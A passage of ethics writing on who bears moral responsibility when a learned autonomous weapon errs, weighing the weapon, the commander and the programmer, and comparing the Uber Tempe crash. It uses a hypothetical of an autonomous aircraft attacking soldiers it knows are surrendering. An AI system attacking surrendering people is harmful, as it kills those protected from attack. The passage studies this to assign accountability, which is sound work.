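The learned weapon meets the avoidance-opportunity condition only formally, since holding fire was among its possible outputs but it could not recognize the reason to do so. Sparrow's aircraft meets the condition in substance, because it knew that the soldiers were surrendering and could have flown on. The commander meets it if he could have used a safer means of attack, or if the attack was not worth the risk. The programmer meets it if she could have tested how the weapon treats surrendering soldiers, limited where it could operate or refused to release it, much as Uber could have made its road tests safer before the Tempe crash.

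When a weapon's behavior is learned, the commander and the programmer will therefore often be responsible, and the weapon will not. Nobody is responsible if the attack was necessary, the commander used the safest means available, and the army tested the weapon carefully but no such testing could have revealed the fault.
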